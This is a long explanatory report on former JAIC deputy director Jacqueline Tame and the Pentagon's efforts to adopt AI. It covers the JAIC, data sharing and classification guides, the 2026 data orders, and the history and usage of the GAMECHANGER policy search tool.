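# Jacqueline Tame on AI adoption at the Pentagon

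## Tame's career and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Jacqueline Tame is a former US intelligence and defense official who served as acting deputy director and first chief performance officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The US Defense Department (DoD, or the Pentagon) set up the JAIC in 2018 to speed the use of AI across the military. Tame said weak algorithms were a smaller obstacle for the department than offices that hoarded their data, rules that people could not easily find or reconcile, and institutional habits that kept both in place.

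Tame's complaint about rules grew out of experience. In interviews for Brookings' *GAMECHANGER*, a case study of the policy search tool she founded, she described how operators planning counterterrorism missions had to ask lawyers working far away about compliance. The lawyers lacked the context and some of the facts, so their answers came slowly and often did not settle what the operators could do. She concluded that the department could fix many other things too if its staff understood what was in its policies and how one rule affected another.

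### What the JAIC was

Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in a memo dated 27 June 2018. He placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Deasy's side of the Pentagon ran networks and information systems. Mike Griffin, the undersecretary for research and engineering, was a far more prominent advocate of AI, but the memo gave him no clear role in the new office.

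The center was to coordinate the department's AI work and supply common standards, tools, shared data, reusable technology and expert advice that every part of the department could use. The armed services and defense agencies had to clear any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year with Deasy's office, but they kept control of smaller ones. That left much of the work outside the center's control, since even Google's first contract under Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing surveillance video with AI, was worth only $9 million. Maven was nonetheless to be the first of the JAIC's "National Mission Initiatives", large projects that cut across the services. Google was then pulling out of Maven after employees protested, and Shanahan's memo called for speed but also for a commitment to military ethics and AI safety.

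Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense at the time that the department did not keep all the surveillance and intelligence data it collected, and that much of what it kept was in formats that machine learning could not easily use. Outside analysts therefore saw data as a bottleneck from the week the center opened, so the view did not begin with Tame.

According to official testimony from 2019, held by the National Security Archive, the center's tasks were to accelerate the delivery of AI, widen its effect across the department and synchronize existing work. By the beginning of 2021, the JAIC described two kinds of project on its website. It ran the national initiatives itself. Each "component" initiative solved a problem for one service or agency, which ran the project with help from the JAIC on money, data management and shared infrastructure. By then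 the center was putting more of its effort into helping others build AI, a change it called JAIC 2.0.

The center had practical weaknesses. Brookings reports that for much of the first year, many of its staff were on temporary assignment from other offices, and their regular jobs had nothing to do with the JAIC. The center also could not award contracts itself and had to buy through other DoD offices, which caused delays. Its leadership changed often. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (a different Shanahan from the deputy secretary) took charge in December 2018 after running Project Maven (U.S. Air Force, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*). On 1 June 2020 the center's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, replaced him as acting director (Security Magazine, *Nand Mulchandani Assumes Role as Acting Director*). By early January 2021 the director was Lieutenant General Michael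 Groen.

Common Mission Project's *Jacqueline Tame*, her own biography, lists the JAIC's size in her time as more than 200 people and $250 million, but does not specify whether the money was an annual budget. In 2021 the department announced plans to reorganize its main technology offices. At the end of that year it decided to fold the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over all the center's programs in summer 2022.

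### The intelligence agencies and the House review

Tame's early career was in intelligence, mostly in planning and management. She began at the CIA, leading a team of futures analysts whose work informed decisions about what to buy and invest in. At the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, she helped write the agencies' shared priorities and led policy reviews across them and DoD. She then moved to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main agency for intelligence on foreign militaries, where she managed a counterterrorism mission and advised the agency's chief performance officer and deputy director on policy. After a year's fellowship with the Navy, she became the DIA's chief of customer engagement. The customers were the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field.

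After a decade in the executive branch, Tame joined the House Intelligence Committee staff to monitor the DIA. The committee already thought the agency had taken on too much. According to C4ISRNET's *House intel committee looks to streamline DIA* (2017), the committee wrote in its July 2017 report that the agency's functions had grown from 19 to more than 100. The DIA's own website gave a figure of 87 missions, though the two counts may cover different things.

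The DIA had taken on some of those jobs because they "don't necessarily fit anywhere else", a congressional official said in Roll Call's *House Eyes Overhaul of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2017). The official cited a task force that assessed the damage from leaks of classified information as an example of a job without proper funding. A second congressional aide thought the Treasury, with its existing expertise, was better placed than the DIA to trace terrorist groups' money. The committee wanted to end or move both activities, along with several others, and planned a fuller review before going further.

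According to her biographies, Tame led that review for 14 months. The House Intelligence Committee (2019) did not name her or any other staff member when it released the results in June 2019, but its timeline is consistent with hers. The bipartisan study began in spring 2017 and ended in late 2018, and included more than a year of staff work. The committee praised the DIA's intelligence on foreign military capabilities but found the agency weaker in analysis, in support for planning and targeting, and in managing the collection of defense intelligence. It attributed these faults partly to a convoluted chain of command and partly to the duties the agency had steadily accumulated.

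It made four recommendations:

1. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense should decide which of the DIA's roles to move, merge or end, and create a framework for assigning new ones.
2. The Secretary should separate the intelligence directorate of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, from the DIA administratively.
3. The Secretary should transfer the DIA's department-wide management duties to the Joint Staff's director for intelligence.
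4. The DIA should start an "Entrepreneur-in-Residence" program to bring in outside expertise and encourage innovation among its staff.

By the time of the release, the government had started on some of the recommendations, such as moving the National Intelligence University out of the DIA. After a classification review, the committee could publish only the executive summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the recommendations.

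According to her biographies, Tame also put findings and recommendations from the review into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 1626 of that act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, closely matches the first recommendation. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a "repeatable process" for adding, moving or ending intelligence missions. Each proposal needs a justification and a list of the parts of government that already do the work. For a new mission, officials must also work out which part of the department should take it on, given its existing duties, and where the resources will come from. The section also calls for a shared lexicon, so that DoD and the Director of National Intelligence use terms the same way.

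The act became law on 13 August 2018, some months before the committee finished its review, so any findings that reached the act must have come from work still in progress. RAND's *Explaining the Defense Intelligence Agency's Critical Role in National Security* (2019), by a DIA veteran, quotes almost the same language from a proposed intelligence authorization act, which applied it to the DIA by name. None of this contradicts Tame's account, but it leaves open how much of the wording was hers.

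In late 2018 Tame returned to the Pentagon to help carry out the reforms she had recommended, as senior advisor for strategic assessment and integration to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. A process of the kind in section 1626 requires knowing which office already holds each duty and under what directive, and DoD had no quick way to find out. That same season, Tame proposed to Jack Shanahan that the JAIC build what became GAMECHANGER, a tool to map the department's policies, and told him that it was "congressionally mandated". She may have had section 1626 in mind, although the section calls for a process and doesn't mention software.

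### Deputy director and chief performance officer

Tame therefore came to the JAIC first as a client. Brookings dates her move into the center to 2019, when she accepted "a position of greater responsibility" there. That date is plausible but uncertain. A DIA article about one of the agency's officers places him on the GAMECHANGER team at the Pentagon's intelligence office during 2019, which is consistent with Tame moving late that year or in early 2020. Brookings also attributes a change in the tool's design to her departure for the new job, but the joint team with the contractor Booz Allen that made the change began work only in March 2020. She could have moved in 2019 and stayed closely involved for some months.

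Tame was deputy director of the JAIC by 4 January 2021, when an archived JAIC web page listed her in that post without the word "acting". Edwards (2021), in *Jacqueline Tame*, still called her acting deputy director on 10 March. Mark Gorak, a retired Army colonel who had run personnel analytics for the Army, replaced her in April, according to Leadership Connect's *Mark Gorak*.

The deputy director was the senior adviser to the director and helped lead the center. According to a later biography, Tame oversaw daily operations, advised on the federal budget and represented the JAIC to the White House and Congress. Potomac Officers Club's *Jacqueline Tame*, a biography from her time in the post, has a narrower list of duties that does not include running the center from day to day. It covers a method for assessing AI work across the department, campaigns to win support for the center's projects,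 and relations with Congress and other outside bodies, with the aim of "ensuring sustained financial investment".

A chief performance officer finds out whether an organization is achieving its purpose. At the JAIC, Tame designed what her biography describes as DoD's first performance framework for AI. It started from the duties that law and policy assigned to each body, added measures of success defined by the body's customers, and aimed to produce outcome data that officials could collect consistently. As in the DIA review, the approach was to establish who was supposed to do what, then ask the people who depended on the work whether they were getting it.

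Tame spent her career on budgets, mandates, oversight and customers, and her postgraduate degrees are in public affairs and national security studies. She was well placed to see offices withhold data or misread their own rules. She had a less direct view of how good the department's algorithms were, so the claim that they mattered less than the institution needs support from people who built and tested them.

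### Later posts and the public record

Tame moved into the private sector within weeks. Clarifai, which sells image and language AI to government agencies and other customers, announced on 28 May 2021 that she was a senior advisor and member of its public sector advisory council (Clarifai, 2021). She was also a founding partner of Title 60 Strategies, a firm advising on defense policy, technology and legislation. The biography that mentions this role is undated but gives the JAIC as her most recent post. She then worked as vice president for innovation at Landus, a farm cooperative in Iowa, and by 2022 was director of government affairs at the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jacqueline Tame*. By February 2024 she was an operating partner at the venture capital firm Playground Global. On 6 February the Silicon Valley Defense Group, a nonprofit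 that works to bring new technology into national security, made her its acting executive director, according to Playground Global's *Silicon Valley Defense Group Announces Jacqueline Tame as Acting Executive Director* (2024). From May 2021 onward, she had a professional interest in the government buying more commercial technology.

The record of Tame's own statements is thin and consists mainly of short trade-press reports from her time at the JAIC, the Brookings interviews, and an episode of the Army podcast The Convergence, *Bringing AI to the Joint Force*, on which she appeared with the center's heads of AI ethics policy and of testing. The Brookings study is the most detailed. It draws on interviews with Tame and with the tool's developers and users, but it relies largely on her recollection years later for its account of the project's origins. A Google grant fund supported the study,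 and Booz Allen, which built the tool, supplied some of the data.

The biographies are the only source for much of her career, and they need more caution. Event organizers and employers publish them to present a speaker or colleague well, and several share whole paragraphs word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are probably reliable on job titles, but they can claim more than the evidence supports when they describe results. They credit GAMECHANGER with cutting policy and legal queries "from months to seconds", whereas a user interviewed by Brookings said a typical search for references went from three hours to ten minutes.

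## Data sharing and the shift from building AI to enabling it

Tame made her case about data most fully at an online conference on technology for the intelligence agencies, held on 9 and 10 February 2021. The organizer was AFCEA NOVA, the northern Virginia chapter of an association for people in military communications and electronics. Breaking Defense's *Culture, Not Tech, Is Obstacle To JADC2* (2021) reports her remarks in a mix of quotations and summary, so some of the links between her points are the reporter's.

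### The argument about ownership

Pieced together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The services and commands were by then building AI themselves, and some had become good at it. Tame named Army Futures Command, Special Operations Command and the Air Force.
2. Their systems did not work together. Operations that cross service lines need AI that can draw on data from many organizations, and the "connective tissue" for that was missing.
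3. DoD had "several thousand" security classification guides, the documents that state which information about a program is secret and at what level. These "basically ensure that people can say they own data".
4. Ownership of this kind conflicts with the department's policy that data is a strategic asset, which the whole department should be able to use.
5. The obstacle therefore lies in how people think and how offices work, so education and better processes have to come before technology.

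Tame applied this to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the effort to share targeting data, intelligence and orders across all the services and with allies. She saw JADC2 as a question of how the force would fight, but in her experience people first took it for a communications or IT problem. She said "you can't just sprinkle AI on all these legacy systems" and expect them to work together.

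"Several thousand" was probably too high. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) counted 2,139 guides at the start and 1,810 at the end, after officials had canceled some and merged others. A classified annex may list more. The count matters less than what a guide does. Each guide lists the information that needs protection, with the level of secrecy, the reason and the date when the secrecy ends, and an official with classification authority signs it. This doesn't make anyone the owner of the data, but it gives the signing office a say over who may see the information, and an office that wants to keep its data can point to the guide. Tame's wording fits this, since she said only that the guides let people *say* they own data.

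Tame's argument is weaker where it moves from data ownership to education as a remedy. A program manager may understand why sharing would help and still refuse, because the manager would take the blame for a leak and get no credit for another service's success. Teaching that manager about data would change little, but an order to share or a different set of rewards might help. Tame did mention processes alongside education, but she didn't say which ones in the reported remarks.

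Her director, Michael Groen, shared this view, and a month later called culture and process the biggest barriers to AI at the Pentagon, according to *JAIC Chief* (Waterman, 2021). Her remarks are best read as the center's position, which she put more bluntly than most.

### An invented example: two services and one target

Suppose an Army unit intercepts radio signals from a mobile missile launcher while a Navy aircraft tracks vehicles in the same area by radar. A JADC2 targeting system needs both sets of data, because the intercept identifies the launcher and the radar gives its exact position.

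The Army's classification guide classifies the intercept as top secret because its details would reveal how sensitive the receiver is. The targeting system runs on a secret-level network, so the operators cannot send the intercept there. Software could remove the revealing details and pass on only the vehicle type, area and time. Pentagon planners want to move in this direction. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), their plan for JADC2 calls for a foundation for "data-centric security", which protects the data itself as well as the systems that hold it. But an official still has to decide that the stripped version is only secret. Software also needs rules it can process, but only 202 of the 1,591 electronic guides in the 2022 review were machine-readable.

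The Navy's radar tracks use their own coordinate format and time stamps, and the system has no application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to request data from another. Engineers can fix nearly all of this with a converter and an interface if someone pays for the work and the Navy explains what each field means.

Suppose that the engineers have built the converter and the Navy's guide allows sharing, but the program manager still refuses, fearing that Army analysts will misread the tracks and that the Navy will be blamed for a bad strike. Better software could record the request and show senior officers that the data exists, but it could not make the manager agree. Tame knew this kind of difficulty firsthand, since GAMECHANGER's team had trouble getting documents from the offices that held them.

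Software would thus solve the format problem almost entirely, the classification problem in part, and the refusal to share data hardly at all. The targeting system gets no usable picture until all three are solved. This supports Tame's warning about legacy systems, but it also means that even a well-educated Navy could not help the Army without a converter.

### JAIC 2.0

The center had begun to act on this diagnosis before Tame's speech. Groen presented JAIC 2.0 to reporters on 24 November 2020, according to MeriTalk. The JAIC had developed more than 30 AI products by then, which Groen called "not transformational enough", as Federal News Network reported. One of the first was a computer vision tool for tracking wildfires, which the National Guard took over, according to FedScoop's *'JAIC 2.0' moves away from building products*. A department of DoD's size could adopt many such tools without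 changing much. Groen wanted the center to look for offices with problems and help solve them, while still building some AI of its own.

The main technical piece was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform where developers across the department could find data and tools and then build, test and field AI. Groen was thinking of units without their own data scientists, which might reuse training data or an algorithm from another program. DoD signed a $106 million contract for the platform in August 2020. Tame preferred to call it a "fabric" because the services already had smaller platforms that the JAIC hoped to connect. According to Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's Common Development Platform Reaches IOC*, the platform later reached initial operating capability, meaning a first version was ready for use. Several projects were already running on it by then.

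The platform was of little use to an office with messy data, so the center also arranged contracts to clean it up. In spring 2021 it invited bids for Data Readiness for AI Development, a five-year agreement worth up to $240 million that other parts of the military could also use to place orders (FedScoop's *JAIC looking for 'data readiness' services for military*). The work covered everything from collecting data to labeling it, up to the start of model training, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon seeks commercial solutions to get its data ready for AI* (2021). The JAIC also planned contracts for test services. "Flyaway teams" would visit organizations that were new to AI and help them understand what data they had and what they would need to do with it.

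The center planned to provide mostly technology and contracted labor, although Breaking Defense described JAIC 2.0 as education-first. The flyaway teams came closest to education. As Groen and Tame described it, the plan did not let the JAIC overrule an office that would not release its data. In the missile launcher example, JAIC 2.0 would have helped the Navy pay for a converter but done little about the manager.

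Six months after the launch, Groen said the effort needed to move much faster, MeriTalk reported. The data-preparation contracts continued after the JAIC ended, and its successor, the CDAO, still lists them in *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) BOA*.

### Why logistics came first

Tame explained the center's choice of projects in a March 2021 interview with Federal News Network. The JAIC was working with the joint logistics organizations, including US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, and the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies. Their work is much like supply chain and inventory management in a large company. Tame said the technology in such back-office areas was "actually pretty mature" and data was abundant, so AI could spread there quickly and bring the biggest return on investment.

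This is a sensible way to choose early projects. It also avoids some of the classification problem, though Tame did not give that as a reason. Helicopter repair records usually reveal less about intelligence sources than targeting data does.

Abundant data can still be poor. The center's work with the 160th aviation regiment, which flies helicopters for special operations forces, started with maintenance records full of wrong codes. An AI tool corrected more than 400,000 old entries and suggested the right code when mechanics made new ones. This obstacle was technical, and software removed much of it. In the same interview, Tame allowed for such obstacles when she described the barriers to AI in the field as "technical or policy or even cultural in some cases", a more balanced account than the one she gave at the conference.

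Logistics data is still scattered five years later. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, awarded two contracts for prototypes of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. The tool is meant to gather logistics data from the services and commands and use AI to predict shortages, according to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey, a logistics planner at US Northern Command, called bringing together data from numerous DoD systems a longstanding challenge. He expects the tool to do in seconds what takes a group of planners days or weeks, but the trials run until at least March 2027. Tame was probably right that logistics was a good place to start, but joining up the data was much more work than "abundance" suggests.

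### Good reasons to refuse

Some refusals to share are justified, though Tame's reported remarks allow for few of them. The best official case for classification is in the Department of Defense review's passage on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from satellite images and maps. For each classified item in the agency's guide, its officials explain why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure could do, and whether the source, the method or the mission most needs protection. An enemy who learns where a picture came from may be able to hide from the next one, even if the picture shows nothing important.

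Explanations like these would also help distinguish offices that are protecting data from those that are hoarding it, because an office that cannot name any damage from sharing has a weak case for refusing. In 2017, the agency merged all its guides into one searchable guide, which it can now revise in weeks or months instead of years. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was consolidating 150 guides into four. Both changes belong to the "processes" part of Tame's remedy and can be made without disclosing any secrets.

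AI makes classification guidance harder to simplify. The JAIC's staff considered a single classification guide for all the department's AI but decided it would not be feasible, because the field was changing too fast and an AI system's classification does not necessarily follow from that of its data. The system's output can therefore need different protection from its inputs. The staff instead recommended common principles, with detailed guidance left to individual programs. DoD published this after Tame had left, but it is a real difficulty for her argument, since some of the guides exist because programs differ.

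### From the data decrees to the 2026 orders

In May 2021, shortly after Tame's time at the JAIC, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to settle the question with a memo, *Creating Data Advantage*. Its "data decrees" required, among other things, that every part of the department keep catalogs of its data and of how others could access it.

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers then under Michael Bloomberg, looked at the results in January 2024. Its members and staff spoke with almost 100 data leaders over 90 days. The board's *Building a DoD Data Economy* concluded that the decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale" and blamed unfocused implementation. Hicks had taken more than two years to begin routine, data-based evaluations of her senior officials. The CDAO was supposed to lead, but its powers over data were unclear beyond a legal right of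 access.

Much of the study supports Tame. The board found a bias toward protecting systems and hoarding data, and called classification guidance "broken", though its source for that was a 2016 congressional hearing. One anonymous service member said of blocked projects that "often it's not the person, but the rules the person follows". The board wanted to replace "need-to-know" with a "responsibility-to-provide", which would require offices to offer their data to those who could use it. It also found that training taught staff to protect data but not how their own work helped produce it, which is close to Tame's case for education.

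But the board also found many obstacles that education would not fix. Many systems in the field had no APIs, and the quickest way to move large amounts of data was sometimes to mail hard drives. Some of the owners unwilling to share data were companies. DoD often lacked contractual rights to data from systems it paid for, and contractors could lose revenue by opening their systems to others. The board's first recommendation was therefore to change the law on defense contracts. Tame's conference remarks were about offices inside the government and did not address the problems with contractors.

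In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth went back to the decrees and ordered the CDAO to enforce them. Every component had 30 days to hand over its catalogs, nearly five years after Hicks had first required them. Hegseth made three changes of more substance:

- The CDAO may direct the release of any of the department's data to people with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines.
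- An office that denies a CDAO request must justify this within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who resolves the matter or takes it to the deputy secretary.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute.

These rules require an office that refuses a request to justify its refusal. In a speech quoted in GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), Hegseth said of such offices that "they better have a good justification". The under secretary who hears the justification also oversees the CDAO, so an office has to defend its refusal to the requester's boss. The seven-day rule does not cover requests from one service to another, so the Army in the invented example would need the CDAO to make the request. If the CDAO did, the Navy manager would probably give in. The top-secret intercept would be harder to get. Hegseth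 left security guidelines in force and did not mention classification guides in the unclassified strategy, and DoD had issued a new manual on how to write those guides only a year earlier (*Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide*, 2025).

A second memo of the same date, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), covers the technology. The deputy secretary split Advana, the department's central data and analytics platform, into three teams. One is building a War Data Platform to give AI developers standardized access to data from across the department. Another supports the financial audit, and the third sorts through Advana's remaining applications and moves them to the new platform. Financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data come first, largely because the department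 wants to pass a full audit for fiscal 2028. The new platform has its own director, who is managing the move from Advana, according to CDAO's *Elizabeth Chirico*.

Officials still have to deal with a lot of old technology. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said later in 2026 that many procurement and financial systems were never designed to share data, and that the department was trying to connect them with new software (GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, saw the strategy partly as an attempt to focus the CDAO on data, but left open whether the department would have the discipline to avoid creating separate AI programs (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*).

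The 2026 approach relies first on orders and second on technology, with a small role for education, which Tame put first. Hegseth asked for plans to hire and develop AI specialists, and projects such as GenAI.mil are meant to give all staff AI tools, but neither memo provides for teaching offices why or how to share their data. The closest effort is an older program in which the CDAO sends specialist teams to the combatant commands to help them manage data and eventually build their own tools, much as the JAIC's flyaway teams were meant to do.

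## GAMECHANGER: an AI tool for finding and applying Pentagon policy

Tame had tried to fix the Pentagon's problem with rules before she spoke publicly about its data. Her ideas became working software only in GAMECHANGER. The Brookings case study of the tool came out after late October 2025 and, it seems, before the department closed the tool in June 2026. It quotes "power users", who probably value the tool more than most users do. The study's Google funding is a reason to read it with some care, because a Google product has since replaced GAMECHANGER. However, the researchers' advice to keep building small specialized tools alongside the big commercial ones doesn't obviously favor Google.

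### The decision aid and the search engine

Tame wanted to give a decision aid to the operators who were waiting on distant lawyers. An operator would type in the details of the mission and the conditions on the ground, and the software would check them against the department's policies and legal authorities. It would then classify an action as allowed, not allowed, or in need of a lawyer's review.

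To answer such questions, the software would have to work out how the rules relate to each other. As a by-product, officials could have seen which policies were out of date, replaced by later ones or in direct conflict, and cleaned them up. Tame also hoped to link policies to budget data later, so that officials could estimate what a policy change would cost.

The team built what Brookings calls "a DOD policy Google". One of its two main programs, a crawler, recorded the contents of the policy documents. The other used those records to index each document's language, so the software could rank documents by relevance to a search term. The tool also drew a graph with documents as points and references between them as lines, so a user who opened a policy could see at once which other documents it cited.

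A hypothetical case shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a river floods a town and the commander of a nearby base wants to lend it generators. One directive lets commanders lend equipment in an emergency, but a later instruction from a different office requires headquarters to approve every loan. A search for "equipment loan" finds both documents in seconds, and the graph links each to the law they both cite. If neither document cites the other, the graph doesn't link them directly, and the commander gets no warning that they conflict. The decision aid would have had to identify from each document who may do what, and under which conditions. It would then have had to recognize that the rules conflict here and either determine which one outranks the other or refer the commander to a lawyer.

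Some official descriptions of the tool go beyond search. JAIC's *Meet the Gamechanging App That Uses AI to Simplify DoD Policy Making* (2021) described a planned feature that would compare a draft policy with the whole collection and flag similar documents, paragraphs and sentences. CDAO's flyer *GAMECHANGER Slick Sheet 2024* (2024) lists "gap and duplication/conflict analysis" among the tools, but Brookings found that the tool did not reconcile or summarize policies. Both could be true if the "conflict analysis" only flagged similar passages. A program that measures similarity will match two paragraphs whether they are identical or differ only by the word "not", so a person still has to read both and decide whether they conflict.

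### How the team got it built

Tame approached Jack Shanahan in late 2018 and told him the tool would save lives and billions of dollars. Shanahan and his deputy had run into the same problem in their own work, and he made the tool a flagship project. Tame worked with people on loan from other offices for about eight months, until the JAIC hired an experienced technical project manager. Shanahan also introduced her to Michael Conlin, the department's chief data officer. Two of Conlin's staff had separately settled on the same problem, and together they became what Tame called "a little team".

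The DIA gives a different account of GAMECHANGER's origins. It credits one of its own officers, Jonathan Terrell, and his colleagues in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and doesn't mention Tame. She was working for that office at the time, so the two accounts probably describe the same effort.

The small team wrote code that found links within a set of policies, but its members had no way to move code from their own computers to a shared network. Security rules also kept them from using open-source software that most developers rely on, including the AI tools on the website Hugging Face. One of them called the results "toy things". They concluded that the rules would not change in time and that a private company would have to build the tool.

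Tame wanted to work with Booz Allen, the department's partner on Advana, so that GAMECHANGER could draw on the other data there. The JAIC got the project added to the existing Advana contract on the condition that the small team kept its leadership roles. The government staff also insisted on writing some of the code themselves. That meant working on Booz Allen's systems, and the company worried about risk and liability. Both sides changed their usual practices to allow this, and they agreed to use open-source software and publish GAMECHANGER's code. Booz Allen could develop the tool outside the government's network because many of the policies were already public.

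It took more than a year before full development could start. The joint team of 25 to 30 people began work in March 2020 and released a first version about two months later, in May. Brookings puts the program's funding at $8 million to $15 million between 2019 and 2024.

The language software was a smaller problem. The team looked at commercial products but found none suitable, which Tame attributed to the policies being "not written in English". Booz Allen's *Super Intelligence Simplifies DOD Decision Making* describes how the developers took models that others had trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on the department's own language. A member of the small team told Brookings that they had not needed a machine learning expert with a doctorate and only had to "take the best of the free stuff and apply it on government data".

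Advana had no power to demand data, so the team had to persuade each office to contribute its official documents. GAMECHANGER had 28 sources by February 2022, according to the JAIC, and eventually 53. The collection grew from 38,000 documents to more than 50,000 over the following years. It never covered every policy, so a user who found nothing could not conclude that no rule existed.

The history of the search engine supports Tame's view. The algorithms were mostly free, and much of the trouble came from network rules, contracting and the need to get offices to agree to share. The case of the decision aid is less clear. Brookings attributes its loss to Tame's promotion within the JAIC, which gave her less time for the project and left it without its main champion. The joint team then chose the simpler goal and designed the tool for five types of user, all civilians who research, write,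 review or manage policy rather than operators in the field.

Tame's departure may well explain why the team dropped the goal, but keeping the goal would not have been enough to achieve it. The software would have had to read a description of a mission and apply conflicting rules to it, and the language models of 2020 were poor at that kind of reasoning. A champion could have kept money and people on the problem for longer, but weak algorithms would still have been an obstacle.

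The rest of the small team also left the project, and then the department. One member said the work had done nothing for their career because "nobody was assessing me on software development". Another said in late 2024 that building even a simple application inside the department without involving a company would be almost impossible. The tool moved from the JAIC to the Pentagon's comptroller in February 2022 and to the CDAO that summer.

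### Users and hours saved

Brookings reports that GAMECHANGER grew from roughly 20 unique users in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure cannot be the total at the time, because the JAIC had already counted 7,000 users and 101,000 queries by October 2021. In February 2022, the DIA reported more than 6,000 users and the JAIC reported more than 7,500.

The group that tested the earliest version before its release in 2020 also had twenty people, so the researchers may have attached that number to the wrong year. Or the count may have restarted from zero when the team added a separate tracking tool, Matomo, because it found Advana's own usage figures too crude. If the official figures are right, the number of users roughly tripled between early 2022 and 2025, which is respectable but far less than a thousandfold increase.

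Even 21,000 is under 1 percent of the department's roughly three million personnel. Early users also searched only occasionally, averaging about 14 searches each in the first 17 months. The rollout partly explains the low use. The team gave demonstrations, held office hours and tried a newsletter, but it did not approach the policy offices that needed the tool most, whose staff told Brookings they had heard about it by word of mouth. Privacy rules kept the developers from finding out where most of their users worked. The FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now have their own versions based on GAMECHANGER's code.

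The estimate that GAMECHANGER cuts the search for references from three hours to ten minutes comes from a user who runs an office of five policy officers. One of them looks after 42 personnel policies and works on four or five at a time. Each policy lists references to laws, regulations and directives, which the officer used to check by searching several systems. The user said "let's say" three hours and "probably" ten minutes. The figures are a believable illustration from someone who knows the work, but nobody timed the search, and they don't include the time the officer still spends reading the references and writing the policy.

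A member of the development team made a much larger claim of 16,800 hours a month "of opportunity to save". The developer said that reviewing a policy takes seven hours and that more than 50 organizations often review each one, put the total at about 1,400 hours per policy, and multiplied that by 12 policies a month. But seven hours times 50 organizations is 350 hours per policy, or 4,200 a month. The 1,400-hour figure would be right if each organization had four reviewers, if there were four rounds of review, or if 200 organizations took part, but Brookings does not report any of these. Either monthly total covers the whole review, including the reading and thinking that a search engine cannot do, so the real saving must be smaller.

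In Booz Allen's usage data, the tool returned fewer documents per search over time, while the number that users opened stayed about the same. The Brookings researchers take this as a sign of more accurate results. This is encouraging, but the numbers could look the same if the tool had started to leave out documents that people needed and didn't know about. Ruling that out would require test searches for which experts had already listed every relevant policy. The users interviewed thought they were finding more of the relevant documents than before, which may matter more for compliance work than the time saved.

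### Hartung's objection

William Hartung, a defense budget expert at the Quincy Institute, a think tank, believes GAMECHANGER treats a symptom. In The Intercept's *Pentagon's Budget Is So Bloated That It Needs an AI Program*, he called the need for such a tool "an indictment of how they operate". He argued that the Pentagon and Congress keep adding policies, weapons and spending and rarely get rid of the old ones. In his view, the fault lies in how they make policy, which better searching won't change. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes some of the rules, has called the department's guidance "byzantine and labyrinthine".

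This objection is largely right about the search engine. The tool may have made the problem slightly worse, because people complain less about having too many rules when they can easily find the ones they need. Tame's original design partly answers the objection, since it would have shown officials which rules to cut. But even with a list of conflicts, someone with authority over the different offices that wrote the rules would have to choose between them. The 2022 review cut back the classification guides because the department made officials go through them.

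Tame has since moved closer to Hartung's point. In 2024 she discussed GAMECHANGER on Second Front's podcast episode *Policy as Code*. According to the description of another episode, the Common Mission podcast's *Cracking the Code of Policy*, officials who treated policy as code could simulate the wider effects of a change before making it, much as programmers run tests to see what a change will break. A department that required such a check before issuing any new policy would be changing how it makes rules, which is what Hartung wants. This would be difficult because many rules are vague on purpose. A word like "appropriate" leaves room for a commander's judgment, and whoever turns the rule into code has to decide in advance what the word means.

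### The move to GenAI.mil

On 23 June 2026 the CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER's policy search would move to GenAI.mil, the platform the department launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models. The CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said the move would put the search in a place open to all employees, make users more likely to see notices of changes, and bring in new users. The gain is that far more people will come across GAMECHANGER. Access was never the main problem, since anyone with the department's standard identity card and a connection to its unclassified network could already open it.

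Three days later, the CDAO shut down the old application. It said it was putting GAMECHANGER's data into the platform's AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. Users got a beta version of the new search the same day, with the full version due later in the summer. The CDAO did not say whether it would keep the graph of references.

GenAI.mil has far more users than GAMECHANGER ever had. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that roughly 80,000 used generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration took office.

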